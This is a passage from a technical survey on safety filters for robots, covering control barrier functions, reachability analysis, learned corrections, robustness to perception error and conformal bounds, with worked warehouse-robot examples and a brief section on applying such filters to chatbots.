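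At the crossing, the planner would already have the combinations of robot and worker positions at which the network wrongly reports "nobody", so it would not need to assume that the network's errors are independent. If neither the robot nor the worker moves, a second look must give the same report, and Bayes' rule correctly leaves the belief unchanged. The planner could also compute how far the robot must move for the network to detect a worker in a given place.

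The exact method requires a lot of computation because, as in other exact POMDP methods, the number of stored reward functions grows exponentially with the number of observations. Yan and colleagues therefore also developed an approximate method, which bounds the best achievable reward from above and below and divides the regions further as it plans. They tested it on car-parking and aircraft collision-avoidance problems. It gave consistently tighter lower bounds than the standard solver SARSOP did on a simplified finite model, but it took more computation because of its operations on polyhedra.

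In this model, the network's input is the state of the surroundings, which a few numbers can describe in problems of this size. A warehouse camera produces an image, and even a small one of 512 by 384 has nearly 200,000 pixels. To use the method with such a camera, the designer would have to model how every arrangement of workers, cartons and lighting produces an image. Velez and colleagues considered modelling the surroundings this fully for their door detector but judged it intractable, so they settled for a rule based on the distance between viewpoints.

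## Safety filters that correct a learned controller

A learned controller that receives the exact position of every person and pallet may still drive the robot into a worker, because it can command too high a speed in a situation unlike any in its training. A safety filter checks each proposed command before it reaches the wheels. It passes the command if the robot would stay in the safe set and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that keeps the robot there. The filter works the same way whether the command comes from a neural network, a classical planner or a person with a joystick, so nobody has to prove anything about the controller itself.

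A safety filter can turn the robot a few degrees as well as slow or stop it, whereas a certified scanner can only slow or stop it. The filter resembles the shields that some POMDP planners use, but it adjusts continuous commands instead of removing actions from a list. The basic theory assumes that the filter receives the exact state of the robot and its surroundings, so perception errors weaken the filter's guarantees unless the designer adds a margin for them.

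### How the filter limits a command

Many filters rely on a control barrier function (CBF), written *h*, which is non-negative on the safe set and limits how fast the robot may approach its edge. In the simplest case, the robot drives straight at a pallet, *h* is the distance left before a safety margin, and the command is the forward speed *v*. Driving at *v* reduces *h* by *v* metres every second. The CBF condition limits that rate to a multiple *α* of the distance left:

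*v* ≤ *αh*

With 2 m left to the margin and *α* = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s, so a command of 1.5 m/s passes unchanged. With 0.6 m left, the filter reduces that command to 0.6 m/s. If the controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, the robot begins to slow 1.5 m from the margin. Three seconds later it is about 7 cm away and moving at 7 cm/s, and in theory it never reaches the margin.

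Most robots have several state variables and commands. Suppose the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, *g* describes its effect and *f* is the motion that occurs without it. The condition becomes:

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. If the controller proposes *u*₀, the filter solves this problem:

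minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², subject to the condition above and the limits of the motors and brakes

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in *u*. Software can solve programs this small very quickly. Derajić ran the filter 200 times a second on a delivery robot, ten times as often as the planner whose commands it corrected.

The rule *v* ≤ *αh* assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. With *α* = 2 per second, it permits 1.5 m/s until only 0.75 m is left, but the warehouse robot needs 1.125 m to brake from that speed at 1 m/s². A better function subtracts the braking distance from the distance *d* to the margin:

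*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *a* is the strongest braking available. The command is now an acceleration *u*, and the condition works out as:

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 1.5 m/s with 2 m left, *h* is 0.875 m. With *α* = 1 per second, the robot must brake at 0.42 m/s², but with *α* = 2 per second it may keep its speed. When *h* reaches zero, the condition requires full braking for any value of *α*.

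| *α* (per second) | Distance at which the filter starts braking from 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 m |
| 2 | 1.9 m |
| 5 | 1.4 m |

A small *α* makes the robot slow early and lose time, but a large one leaves little tolerance for effects the model omits. With *α* = 5, an unmodelled delay of 0.3 s, during which the robot travels 0.45 m, takes it past the margin.

Derajić points out that the theory guarantees the robot stays in the safe set, whatever the controller commands, only if three premises hold. The function *h* must satisfy the CBF condition within the robot's real limits, the program must have a solution at every step, and the safe set must contain no collision states. If no available command satisfies the condition, the program returns no command. Designers therefore usually let the program violate the condition at a heavy penalty, so that the robot always receives a command, but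 the guarantee holds only while the violation is zero.

### Finding the states that are already lost

When a robot drives in a straight line towards one pallet, an engineer can derive *h* by hand. Steering, irregular obstacles and moving people require a more general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from a function *c*(*x*), typically the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. The value function *V*(*x*) is the smallest clearance the robot will have from state *x* onwards if it drives to keep that minimum as large as possible.

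The robot can avoid a collision indefinitely if *V* is zero or more, but cannot avoid one if *V* is negative. For a robot that can only brake and is travelling at 1.5 m/s, *V* is 0.875 m when a pallet is 2 m ahead. When the pallet is 1 m ahead, *V* is −0.125 m, so the robot is in an inevitable collision state.

Software usually computes *V* on a grid of states. It first gives every grid point its present clearance, then repeatedly applies this rule:

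*V*(*x*) = min{ *c*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*x*′) }

Here *x*′ is the state that follows *x* after a short time step under command *u*. Each pass lowers the value of states from which even the best command leads to a state with a lower value, so the negative region grows outwards from the obstacles until the values stop changing. To allow for a moving person, the calculation can treat the person as an opponent who chooses the worst motion within set limits. In the version Derajić uses, this opponent can react to the robot's command but cannot anticipate later ones.

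Wherever *V* has a gradient, it satisfies the CBF condition on the safe set for any positive *α*, so it is a natural choice for *h*. No valid barrier can cover a larger safe set under the same model. A filter can also use *V* to decide when to intervene. It passes every command while *V* is well above zero and switches to the best evasive manoeuvre when *V* nears zero.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, a robot described by two position coordinates and a heading needs a million grid points, and adding speed and turning rate raises that to ten billion. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables. The dissertation's grid for a five-variable robot had only seven values each for heading, speed and turning rate. Even with seven values per variable, a quadrotor drone with 13 variables would need about 97 billion points.

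Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. Solving the five-variable problem for one local map took about two seconds on a graphics processor. In that time, the warehouse robot would travel three metres and its local map would change.

### Learning only the correction

Derajić's dissertation of October 2026 moves this computation offline. Software solves the reachability problem for thousands of simulated maps, and a neural network learns from the results to predict solutions for new maps. For the filter that handles static obstacles, a large network reads the current distance map and generates the weights of a much smaller network, which has about 3,600 parameters. The filter then queries only the small network until the next map arrives.

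A network that predicts *V* directly can make an error anywhere, including inside an obstacle. In one comparison, such a network labelled parts of mapped obstacles as safe. Derajić avoids this by using the fact that *V* can never exceed the present clearance *c*, since the smallest clearance from now on includes the clearance now. The learned function therefore takes this form:

*V̂*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) − *r̂*(*x*), with *r̂*(*x*) ≥ 0

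The software measures *c* from the map, and the network supplies only the correction *r̂*, which is never negative because the network's last layer cannot output a negative number. Inside a mapped obstacle *c* is negative, so *V̂* is negative too, however badly the network has learned.

In the straight-line example, the correct value of *r* at 1.5 m/s is the braking distance, 1.125 m. If the network outputs 0.5 m instead when the pallet is 1 m ahead, the filter calculates a value of +0.5 m rather than the true −0.125 m, and treats a robot that is bound to crash as safe. The structure rules out errors inside obstacles but not in the strip in front of them, where braking matters.

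The dissertation tested these functions on a physical delivery robot. In two of the three sets of trials below, the learned function served as a filter. In the other set, the planner used it as a constraint on where each short trajectory could end.

| Trials | With the learned function | Comparison planners |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, ten layouts of static obstacles | 10 of 10 without collision | 2, 4 and 7 of 10 |
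| Constraint in the planner, one or two people crossing | 10 of 10 | 4, 7 and 7 of 10 |
| Later filter, one or two people crossing | 10 of 10 | None tested |

In the static trials, the robot drove at constant speed and had to steer around the obstacles. The filter made a large difference to the planner whose commands it corrected, raising its successes from two layouts to all ten. Another planner, which already had a learned safety constraint, succeeded in seven, but with so few layouts the gap between seven and ten could be chance. A filter whose network predicted *V* directly also completed all ten layouts, so these trials give no evidence that the correction structure prevented collisions. Ten successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69% (95% confidence).

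Simulated crowds were harder. The network evaluated the robot and one pedestrian at a time, and the software combined the results into a single barrier. Over 100 scenarios at each density, the robot completed about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The best comparison planner completed 64% with 15. The simulated pedestrians did not try to avoid the robot, which made the test harsher than most warehouses. Derajić notes that a barrier built from pairs can miss situations where the robot could avoid each pedestrian individually but the pedestrians together block every escape.

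### What remains unproved

The learned function provably excludes mapped obstacles from its predicted safe set, but the absence of collisions has been shown only in experiments. Nobody has shown that *V̂* stays below the true *V* near obstacles, or that the learned function satisfies the CBF condition everywhere in its predicted safe set. The CBF condition depends on the network's value and also on its gradient, which sets the direction in which the filter corrects the command. In the hardware tests, the barrier value sometimes dipped slightly below zero, so the robot briefly left the predicted safe set. Extra clearance around obstacles and people prevented contact.

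The proofs also assume that new obstacles appear only at the edge of the sensed area, far enough away for the robot to react. A worker who steps out from behind a rack violates this assumption, so the filter does not make a blind crossing safe unless the designer adds to the map a worker who might be hidden there.

The last method in the dissertation extends the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables. For many robots, the best evasive command at any instant is an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering. The software therefore searches sequences of extreme commands from sampled states, without a grid, and trains the network on the results. For each of 15 simulated systems, fewer than 1.2% of the states that the network labelled safe led to a violation, averaged over training runs. This is good evidence that the method scales, but the tests do not establish an upper bound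 on the error rate. The number of extreme combinations also doubles with each independent command. Six commands give 64 combinations, which was manageable, but a humanoid with dozens of joints would have too many to search.

Training examples were essential because a network trained only to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation sometimes failed completely, even on a pendulum with two state variables. Any constant below the lowest value of *c* satisfies the equation, so training can produce a solution that does not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

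### Spills and toppled loads

The methods above need a measured quantity, such as distance, that becomes negative when something goes wrong, but no simple formula gives the distance to a spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both the hazard and its dynamics from camera images. In one test task, a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks up the bottom of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, although the image shows no spill yet.

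Their method first trains a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state changes after each action. A classifier then learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure. Its score *ℓ*(*z*) for latent state *z* takes the place of distance in the reachability calculation:

*V*(*z*) = min{ *ℓ*(*z*), max over *u* of E[*V*(*z*′)] }

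E denotes the average over the next states *z*′ that the model predicts. The latent state can have hundreds of dimensions, 544 in one experiment, so *V* cannot be computed on a grid. Nakamura and colleagues instead approximate *V* by reinforcement learning inside the world model, where the software can practise recoveries without causing more real spills.

The learned safety monitor had a reported F1 score of 0.984 across the tests, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation, so more than a third remained. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements to prevent spills and still worked with new bag colours and backgrounds. The hardware demonstrations were qualitative, so they do not give a failure rate.

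Two approximations can make the learned value too optimistic. The first is averaging over predicted outcomes, which can hide a rare bad one. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several samples instead. The second is discounting the future, which the learning method does so that the calculation converges. Suppose failure is unavoidable after ten steps, so the safety score is +1 for those steps and −1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the calculated value at the start is about +0.3, which wrongly indicates that the state is safe. With a factor of 0.99, it is about −0.8, which is correctly negative.

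Any assurance such a filter gives depends on the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The data must be varied enough, and include enough failures, for the networks to recognise what leads to harm. Warehouse staff could deliberately topple cartons from a cart to collect examples of failure. They could not deliberately injure people, so hazards to people would need simulation, dummies or a hand-written rule.

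### When the filter gets in the way

A filter that labels every state unsafe never lets a dangerous command through, and training can produce one by accident. In Derajić's tests, networks for three of the 15 systems predicted no safe states when the training examples came from commands sampled across the whole permitted range. Such sampling rarely finds the sustained extreme manoeuvres that would keep the system safe, so recoverable states appear unsafe. A test that counts only collisions would give these networks a perfect score, so the dissertation also measures the share of the state space that a network correctly labels safe.

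Worst-case assumptions about how people move can also make the robot stop, which is known as the freezing robot problem. Assuming tighter limits on their motion lets the robot keep driving, but the guarantee then does not cover a worker who exceeds those limits. This may explain some of the failures in the crowd simulations, where pedestrians could turn more sharply than the barrier's model allowed.

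A robot can also get stuck even when every command is safe. Suppose its destination lies directly behind a pallet and the controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s straight ahead. If *h* depends only on distance, turning on the spot doesn't change it immediately, so steering doesn't help satisfy the condition. The nearest permitted command is therefore to continue straight ahead at a lower speed. The robot creeps up to the pallet and stays there, because the filter corrects one command at a time without taking the destination into account. In Derajić's drone simulations, where a simple controller headed straight for the goal and only the filter handled obstacle avoidance, some runs ended in a timeout rather than a collision.

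Putting the safety constraint inside the planner can prevent some deadlocks, because the planner can compare a detour with waiting. In the trials with crossing pedestrians, the planner with the learned constraint averaged 12.8 seconds per trip, compared with 13.0 to 14.7 seconds for the others. But the planner applied the constraint only to its predicted final state, 20 times a second, while the filter checked the current state much more often. A robot can use both, with the filter as a last check that rarely has to act.

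Frequent corrections can also pull a robot off its intended path, as happened with Parma and colleagues' robot arm. A learned controller may have no training examples from the places where the filter steers the robot, so it may propose worse commands there.

Safety goals can conflict with each other as well as with the task. If a cart carries a tall stack of cartons, braking hard enough to avoid a worker may topple the stack, in which case no command satisfies both constraints. If the program permits violations at a penalty, the penalties determine which constraint it violates. The designer has to set the penalty for hitting a person high enough in advance that the program always drops the cartons instead.

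### Filters for AI systems beyond robots

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI systems in general, including chatbots. It argues that an output cannot be judged safe in isolation because harm often depends on how a person responds to it. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Advice to put the food in a bowl is harmless, but the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

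They distinguish human values, which a system should promote as well as it can, from critical needs, which it must never violate. Their filter has a fallback policy designed only for safety, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail this check.

| | Warehouse robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds | The model's internal representation of the conversation |
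| Action | Speed and turning rate | The next word or sentence |
| Person's possible behaviour | Walking in any direction below a top speed | Any response within limits that the designer sets |
| Failure | A collision | Injury, financial ruin or psychological harm |

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem for this general case. If the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback, the filtered system never enters a state that the AI classifies as a failure. This holds for any task policy and any human behaviour within the assumed limits, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. As in robotics, the appeal is that developers could limit the consequences of a large model's actions without understanding everything it might do.

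"Unsafe" is rarely so easy to define. In navigation, a map gives the distance to a collision independently of the network. A conversation has no such measurement, so the system has to learn what counts as failure as well as how to avoid it. Derajić's method can't be applied directly, because it subtracts a learned correction from a measured clearance. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge part of this problem by limiting their theorem to failures the AI can infer, since a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark on a user.

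They suggest that definitions could come from rules set by designers, common sense extracted from the model, direct feedback such as a user reporting an allergy, and inference from a user's behaviour. As anecdotal evidence that common sense can be extracted from a model, they show that GPT-4 identified the danger of a metal bowl in a microwave. Almost everyone agrees on that hazard. People disagree much more about when financial advice becomes reckless or a blunt remark becomes harmful, and more accurate predictions of outcomes cannot settle that disagreement.

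Limits on human behaviour are also harder to set for a chatbot than for a robot. A designer can measure how fast people walk, but almost any sentence could lead to harm if the filter must allow for every conceivable response. Assuming a narrower range of responses makes the chatbot useful again, but the guarantee then excludes people who respond unusually, who may include the most vulnerable. A chatbot also has no fallback as dependable as stopping on a level floor. If someone describes taking an overdose, refusing to answer may delay the help they need.

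## Putting bounds on what perception gets wrong

A safety filter works from an estimate of where things are. If the warehouse robot's perception places a pallet 2 m away when it is really 1.6 m away, the filter permits a speed suited to 2 m, which may be too fast. To restore the guarantee, a designer has to know how wrong the estimate can be. Control engineers have usually asked for a worst-case bound, which the error never exceeds. A statistical bound is weaker, because the error may exceed it with a small, chosen probability.

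### Tightening the filter

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, apply the CBF condition to the estimated state and subtract an allowance for error. For a robot driving straight at a pallet, the ordinary rule is *v* ≤ *αh*, where *h* is the distance left before the safety margin. If the robot has only an estimate *ĥ* that may be wrong by up to *ε*, the true distance could be as short as *ĥ* − *ε*, so the rule becomes:

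*v* ≤ *α*(*ĥ* − *ε*)

With *α* = 1 per second and an estimated 2 m left, the ordinary rule permits 2 m/s. An error bound of 0.4 m reduces this to 1.6 m/s. A robot cruising at 1.5 m/s begins to slow at an estimated 1.9 m instead of 1.5 m, and gradually comes to a halt as the estimate approaches 0.4 m. The true distance left is then between zero and 0.8 m, so the robot may leave as much as 0.8 m of usable floor unused.

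The same allowance works when *h* includes the braking distance. If the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 m/s with an estimated 2 m left and *α* = 2 per second, the ordinary filter lets it keep its speed. Subtracting 0.4 m from *h* means the robot has to brake at 0.37 m/s².

For a general robot with estimated state *x̂*, the condition is:

∇*h*(*x̂*) · (*f*(*x̂*) + *g*(*x̂*)*u*) − *ε*(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃‖*u*‖) ≥ −*αh*(*x̂*)

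The constants *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ limit how fast three quantities can change as the state changes: the effect of uncontrolled motion on *h*, the value *αh*, and the effect of the command on *h*. The true condition can therefore differ from the estimated one by at most the subtracted amount, so if the estimated condition holds with that much to spare, the true one holds too. In the straight-line case, only *L*₂ matters and it equals *α*, which gives the simple rule above.

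The deduction grows with the size of the command *u*. If the robot is unsure whether a pallet lies slightly to its left or right, it is also unsure which way to steer, and a hard turn could make matters worse. With a large enough *ε*, no command may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues therefore derive the largest error that the filter can tolerate in each state:

*ε̄*(*x*) = max{ ‖∇*h* · *g*‖ / (2*L*₃), (∇*h* · *f* + *αh*) / (2(*L*₁ + *L*₂)) }

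The first term is large where commands have a strong and predictable effect, and the second is large where the robot would stay safe without any command. The error has to stay below only one of them. A robot that can stop instantly can tolerate any error by not moving, but many machines can't stop instantly.

### Tests in which the engineers knew the error

One such machine is the Segway, which balances on two wheels and falls over if it locks them. Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway that estimated its position and tilt with a regression model trained on 800 camera images. The ordinary filter let the tilt leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with the error bound *ε* set to 0.2, kept it inside. The model's largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the theorem's premise did not strictly hold.

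Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, applied the same idea to a real Segway that tracked its position with a stereo camera. They compared its position estimates with motion-capture measurements and set *ε* to 0.4 m. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from the origin. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position passed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both positions stayed within the limit. The comparison illustrates the mechanism on hardware but does not give a failure rate.

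Cosner and colleagues also simulated a backup controller one second ahead, 250 times a second, to make sure that a safe command was always available. The filter kept the Segway in states from which the backup controller could steady it before it reached the limit. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) later proved that a safe command exists for a related filter despite motor limits and bounded estimation error.

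*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) simulated several robust filters from 1,000 starting points at each level of estimation error. With filters that required one command to be safe at every possible position, the robot had trouble choosing a side when an obstacle lay straight ahead, and some runs timed out. With filters that added a margin at the estimated position, the robot chose a side more readily but collided more often as the error grew.

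*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) presented a safety filter for uncertain state estimates and tested it on an outdoor tracked robot whose position error grows between global fixes. In simulation at a fairly high error level, a drone using this filter collided in 15.7% of runs, hardly better than the 17.7% with the ordinary filter. Rober and colleagues proposed a filter that assumes the worst case only for the part of the motion that does not depend on the command, and a faster version that uses a trained network for this calculation. The drone did not collide in any of the simulations with either version, although the one with the network has no formal guarantee.

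They also tested the network version on a four-legged robot whose odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided the obstacles in ten of ten runs, compared with seven of ten for the ordinary filter. But they had measured the drift beforehand and chosen the sideways error themselves, so they could set a bound that covered both.

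### Where a bound for a neural network could come from

A warehouse operator does not know the maximum error of a person detector. Comparing the detector's outputs with motion capture gives the largest error in the sample, but the detector may make a larger one during the next shift.

Dean and colleagues suggest a bound based on the density of the training data. For certain regression methods, the error at a state is at most:

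*Lγ* + *σ*/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples within a distance *γ* of that state, *σ* reflects the noise in the labels, and *L* reflects how much the answer can change nearby. Suppose *L* is 1, *γ* is 0.1 m and *σ* is 0.5 m. To keep the error below 0.2 m, the engineer needs more than 25 examples within 0.1 m of every position. An aisle 20 m long and 3 m wide would require nearly 48,000 images for one heading and one arrangement of stock.

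Nobody has shown that a large neural network obeys such a formula. Dean and colleagues call the formula a simplified model and acknowledge that machine-learning theory mostly concerns average error, whereas safety needs a bound at every point. They also assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely. This assumption fails for a camera image of a rack, which looks the same whether or not a worker is behind the rack.

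Misdetections are a further problem because they can cause large position errors. If the detector misses a worker standing two metres ahead and reports ten metres of clear floor, the distance is wrong by eight metres. Setting *ε* = 8 m would make the filter safe in this case, but the robot could then move only if it saw more than eight metres of clear floor.

### Ranking the errors

Conformal prediction replaces the largest possible error with one that new errors seldom exceed. An engineer measures the error in *n* calibration cases, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and takes the *k*-th smallest as the bound:

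*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

The brackets mean "round up", and *δ* is the permitted failure rate. With 400 calibration environments and a target of 85% coverage, (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*) is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the bound is the 341st smallest error.

This works because the error from the next environment, once added to the list, is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. That holds if all 401 environments come from the same source and their order carries no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The probability that the new error is among the lowest 341 is then 341/401, or just over 85%. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or on whether its errors follow a bell curve, so it is attractive for large models that nobody can analyse.

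The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and any one set may contain too many easy environments. With 400 environments, the bound's true coverage usually lies between about 81% and 88%, and it falls short of 85% nearly half the time. An engineer with only one calibration set can compensate by choosing a higher rank. To be 99% confident of at least 85% coverage, the engineer would take roughly the 357th smallest error instead of the 341st.

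### Scoring each room by its worst viewpoint

Dixit and colleagues used this stricter version to calibrate a pre-trained network that draws boxes around chairs in depth-camera data. To withstand closed-loop distribution shift, they gave each room one score, based on its worst viewpoint.

They generated 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square and containing one to five chairs modelled on real furniture. In every room they considered the same 2,000 robot configurations. They then found the smallest distance *q* by which all the boxes had to grow on each side to enclose every visible chair from every viewpoint:

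*U* = min *q* such that *A* ⊆ *B*ₛ + *q* for every viewpoint *s*

*A* is the space the visible chairs occupy, *B*ₛ is the set of boxes the detector draws from viewpoint *s*, and *U* is the room's score. If the boxes are perfect from 1,999 viewpoints but leave out 60 cm of a chair from the last one, the score is 0.6 m. If the detector draws no box for a visible chair, the score is very large, because the boxes around other chairs would have to grow until they covered the missed chair.

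Since the score covers every viewpoint, it doesn't matter which ones the planner later visits. Only the rooms need to be independent of one another, so errors in successive frames can be correlated. A chair that causes errors for ten seconds affects only the score of its own room. The method thus avoids assuming that errors are independent between frames, the assumption that made a second look at the crossing seem more informative than it was.

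The calibration gave a bound of 0.73 m, so the software enlarges every box by that much on each side. A map filter then recovers some of the free floor that the larger boxes cover. If each set of enlarged boxes contains all the chairs, the overlap between the sets must contain them too. The filter therefore marks space as occupied only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes in every view so far.

Suppose a chair occupies the stretch from 3.0 to 3.5 m along a line across the floor. In one view, it appears at 2.8–3.3 m, which becomes 2.07–4.03 m after enlargement. In another, it appears at 3.3–3.8 m, which becomes 2.57–4.53 m. The overlap, 2.57–4.03 m, is half a metre shorter than either enlarged interval and still contains the chair. Repeating a view with the same error leaves the map unchanged. But if the enlarged box from a single view misses the chair, the filter erases the chair from the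 map, and later views cannot restore it.

The proof of safety has four steps:

1. With a probability of at least 85%, the score of a new room is no more than 0.73 m.
2. In such a room, the enlarged boxes contain every visible chair from every viewpoint on the robot's route.
3. Their overlap therefore contains the chairs as well, so the free space on the map contains none.
4. The planner stays within this free space and avoids inevitable collision states, so the robot does not collide.

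Hidden chairs do not count towards the score. The planner handles them by treating space the robot has not yet seen as unknown and staying out of it.

### What the bound achieved and what it cost

In 100 new simulated rooms, the calibrated robot never collided, although it reached its goal slightly less often than the baselines. The baseline that also used conformal prediction, but calibrated on the average error, collided in 14% of rooms and had misdetections in 54%.

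Dixit and colleagues then changed one planner setting, increasing the weight on the remaining distance tenfold. The baseline's misdetection rate rose to 64%, but its collision rate fell to 2%. Counting only collisions would make the baseline look safer, even though its perception had become worse. With worst-viewpoint calibration, misdetections rose from 0% to 2% of rooms, and there were still no collisions.

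The researchers also tested a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts, each with four to eight chairs that the calibration had not included. The robot drove at up to 0.8 m/s and stayed safe in 90% of the trials. The averaging baseline, which enlarged its boxes by only 2 cm, misdetected free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

This is a large improvement, but with only 30 trials, 27 of them safe, the 95% confidence interval for the true safety rate is 73% to 98%. The calibration rooms were also simulated and less crowded than the real ones, so the formal guarantee did not strictly apply. The trials are better evidence that the method tolerates some mismatch between calibration and real rooms than that its safety rate is exactly 85%.

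Safety in 85% of rooms would be far too little for a warehouse, and even this level greatly restricts the robot's movement. If two pallets stand 2 m apart, their enlarged boxes leave a gap of 0.54 m, too narrow for most carts. A robot 0.7 m wide would need the pallets to be nearly 2.2 m apart until the map filter had shrunk the boxes. The enlargement also limits speed. A pallet 2 m ahead appears to be 1.27 m away, so the highest speed from which the warehouse robot can stop in time falls from 1.72 to 1.32 m/s.

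A better detector needs less enlargement. Dixit and colleagues tried using some of the 400 rooms to fine-tune the network and the rest for calibration:

| Rooms for fine-tuning | Rooms for calibration | Enlargement | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

None of the three versions collided. With only 100 rooms left for calibration, reaching the same confidence required a more extreme score from the ranking, and this more than cancelled the benefit of the extra training.

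A conformal bound can also supply the *ε* that a robust filter needs. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the predicted ellipsoid around each obstacle before a safety-critical controller uses it. The controller's guarantee then holds only as often as the enlarged ellipsoids contain the real obstacles.

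### How many environments a small risk requires

The rank rule limits how small a risk any calibration set can support. If *k* exceeds *n*, no measured error is large enough to serve as the bound, and the formula returns infinity. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) states the condition as *δ* ≥ 1/(*n* + 1), so the number of environments required grows in inverse proportion to *δ*, the permitted failure rate.

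| Permitted failure rate | Fewest environments for a finite bound | Fewest for 99% confidence in that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | About 4.6 million |

A million environments with 2,000 viewpoints each would require two billion runs of the detector. A company could do this in simulation, but would then have to show that the simulated warehouses resemble real ones even in their rarest failures. Labelling every obstacle in a million real warehouse layouts is infeasible. Cheng found a similar growth in data requirements when predicting the motion of cars, so the problem is not limited to conformal prediction.

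The bound can still be useless even with enough environments. At the minimum number, it equals the largest score in the set. If the detector completely misses a single pallet in one of the million environments, no enlargement can cover that pallet and the bound is infinite. Conformal prediction measures how severe the rare errors are, but only a better detector or an additional sensor can reduce their severity.

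These rates are per environment, and turning them into failures per hour requires further assumptions about how the robot is used.

### When the obstacles are people

Dixit and colleagues assume that obstacles stay still. The map filter relies on this assumption because a worker could otherwise walk into space that an earlier view marked as free. For moving people, designers usually calibrate the predicted positions instead, as Sheng and colleagues did with their shield for crowds.

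*Safe-Ballbot* does this separately for each future instant, so its basic guarantee covers one instant at a time. To cover 20 instants jointly with 95% probability, a designer can allow each instant a failure rate of only 0.25%. This raises the minimum number of recorded trajectories from 19 to 399 and makes the predicted regions larger.

People also change how they walk when the robot changes how it drives. *CoCoNav* (2026) notes that the standard method is not designed for errors that change over time. Adaptive methods instead adjust the bound while the robot runs:

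*q* ← *q* + *η*(*m* − *δ*)

Here *q* is the bound, *m* the share of recent predictions that failed, *δ* the target and *η* the step size. The bound rises after failures and falls when failures are few. This adjustment controls the long-run failure rate even if people's behaviour changes.

Hu (2026), in *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, used this rule to bound how hard nearby obstacles might accelerate, with separate bounds for slow and fast ones. In a simulated crowd, a drone with no filter completed 95.5% of its flights but collided 39 times. A filter that assumed the worst-case acceleration prevented every collision but reduced completed flights to 83.1%. With the adaptive bounds, the drone completed 95.6% of its flights and did not collide.

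The adaptive limits helped even more in traffic that would not give way, where the drone completed 75.7% of flights, compared with 13.2% when Hu used fixed limits calibrated beforehand. Sudden reversals in the calibration data had pushed the fixed limits so high that the drone hardly ever entered the traffic.

Hu describes the absence of collisions as "a statistical outcome rather than an unconditional guarantee". In the traffic Hu studied, 17% of the drone's plans relied on a prediction that later failed. The drone replanned on almost every control step, so it had usually replaced a plan before the prediction failed, and failures affected only 0.09% of the steps it flew. A heavy cart that needs 1.5 seconds to brake has less chance to correct its plan. Also, even if predictions fail only 1% of the time over the long run, all of the failures could still occur when a worker suddenly changes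 direction.

### Contracts and maps with several labels

Enlarged boxes waste space around an L-shaped sofa or a loosely stacked pallet. A perception contract is a more general statement that the perception error lies within a known set. In the version by Du and colleagues, a network builds each predicted obstacle region from several ellipses. Training rewards it for covering real obstacle points and penalises it for covering free floor.

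In simulated rooms with chairs and sofas, the regions covered at least 95% of the obstacle points in 97.8% to 99.8% of time steps. The robot approached more cautiously when nearby regions had low confidence. In 50 trials per room type, it reached its goal without a collision in 88% of trials with a chair and a sofa and 90% of trials with two sofas. Versions with only one or two ellipses succeeded in 70–76% and 74–86% of trials.

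About one trial in ten thus failed despite high coverage. The guarantee applies to the average share of points covered, so the network can meet it and still miss the corner of a sofa that the robot is about to pass. A worst-case score like the one Dixit and colleagues used would count that miss as a failure for the whole room.

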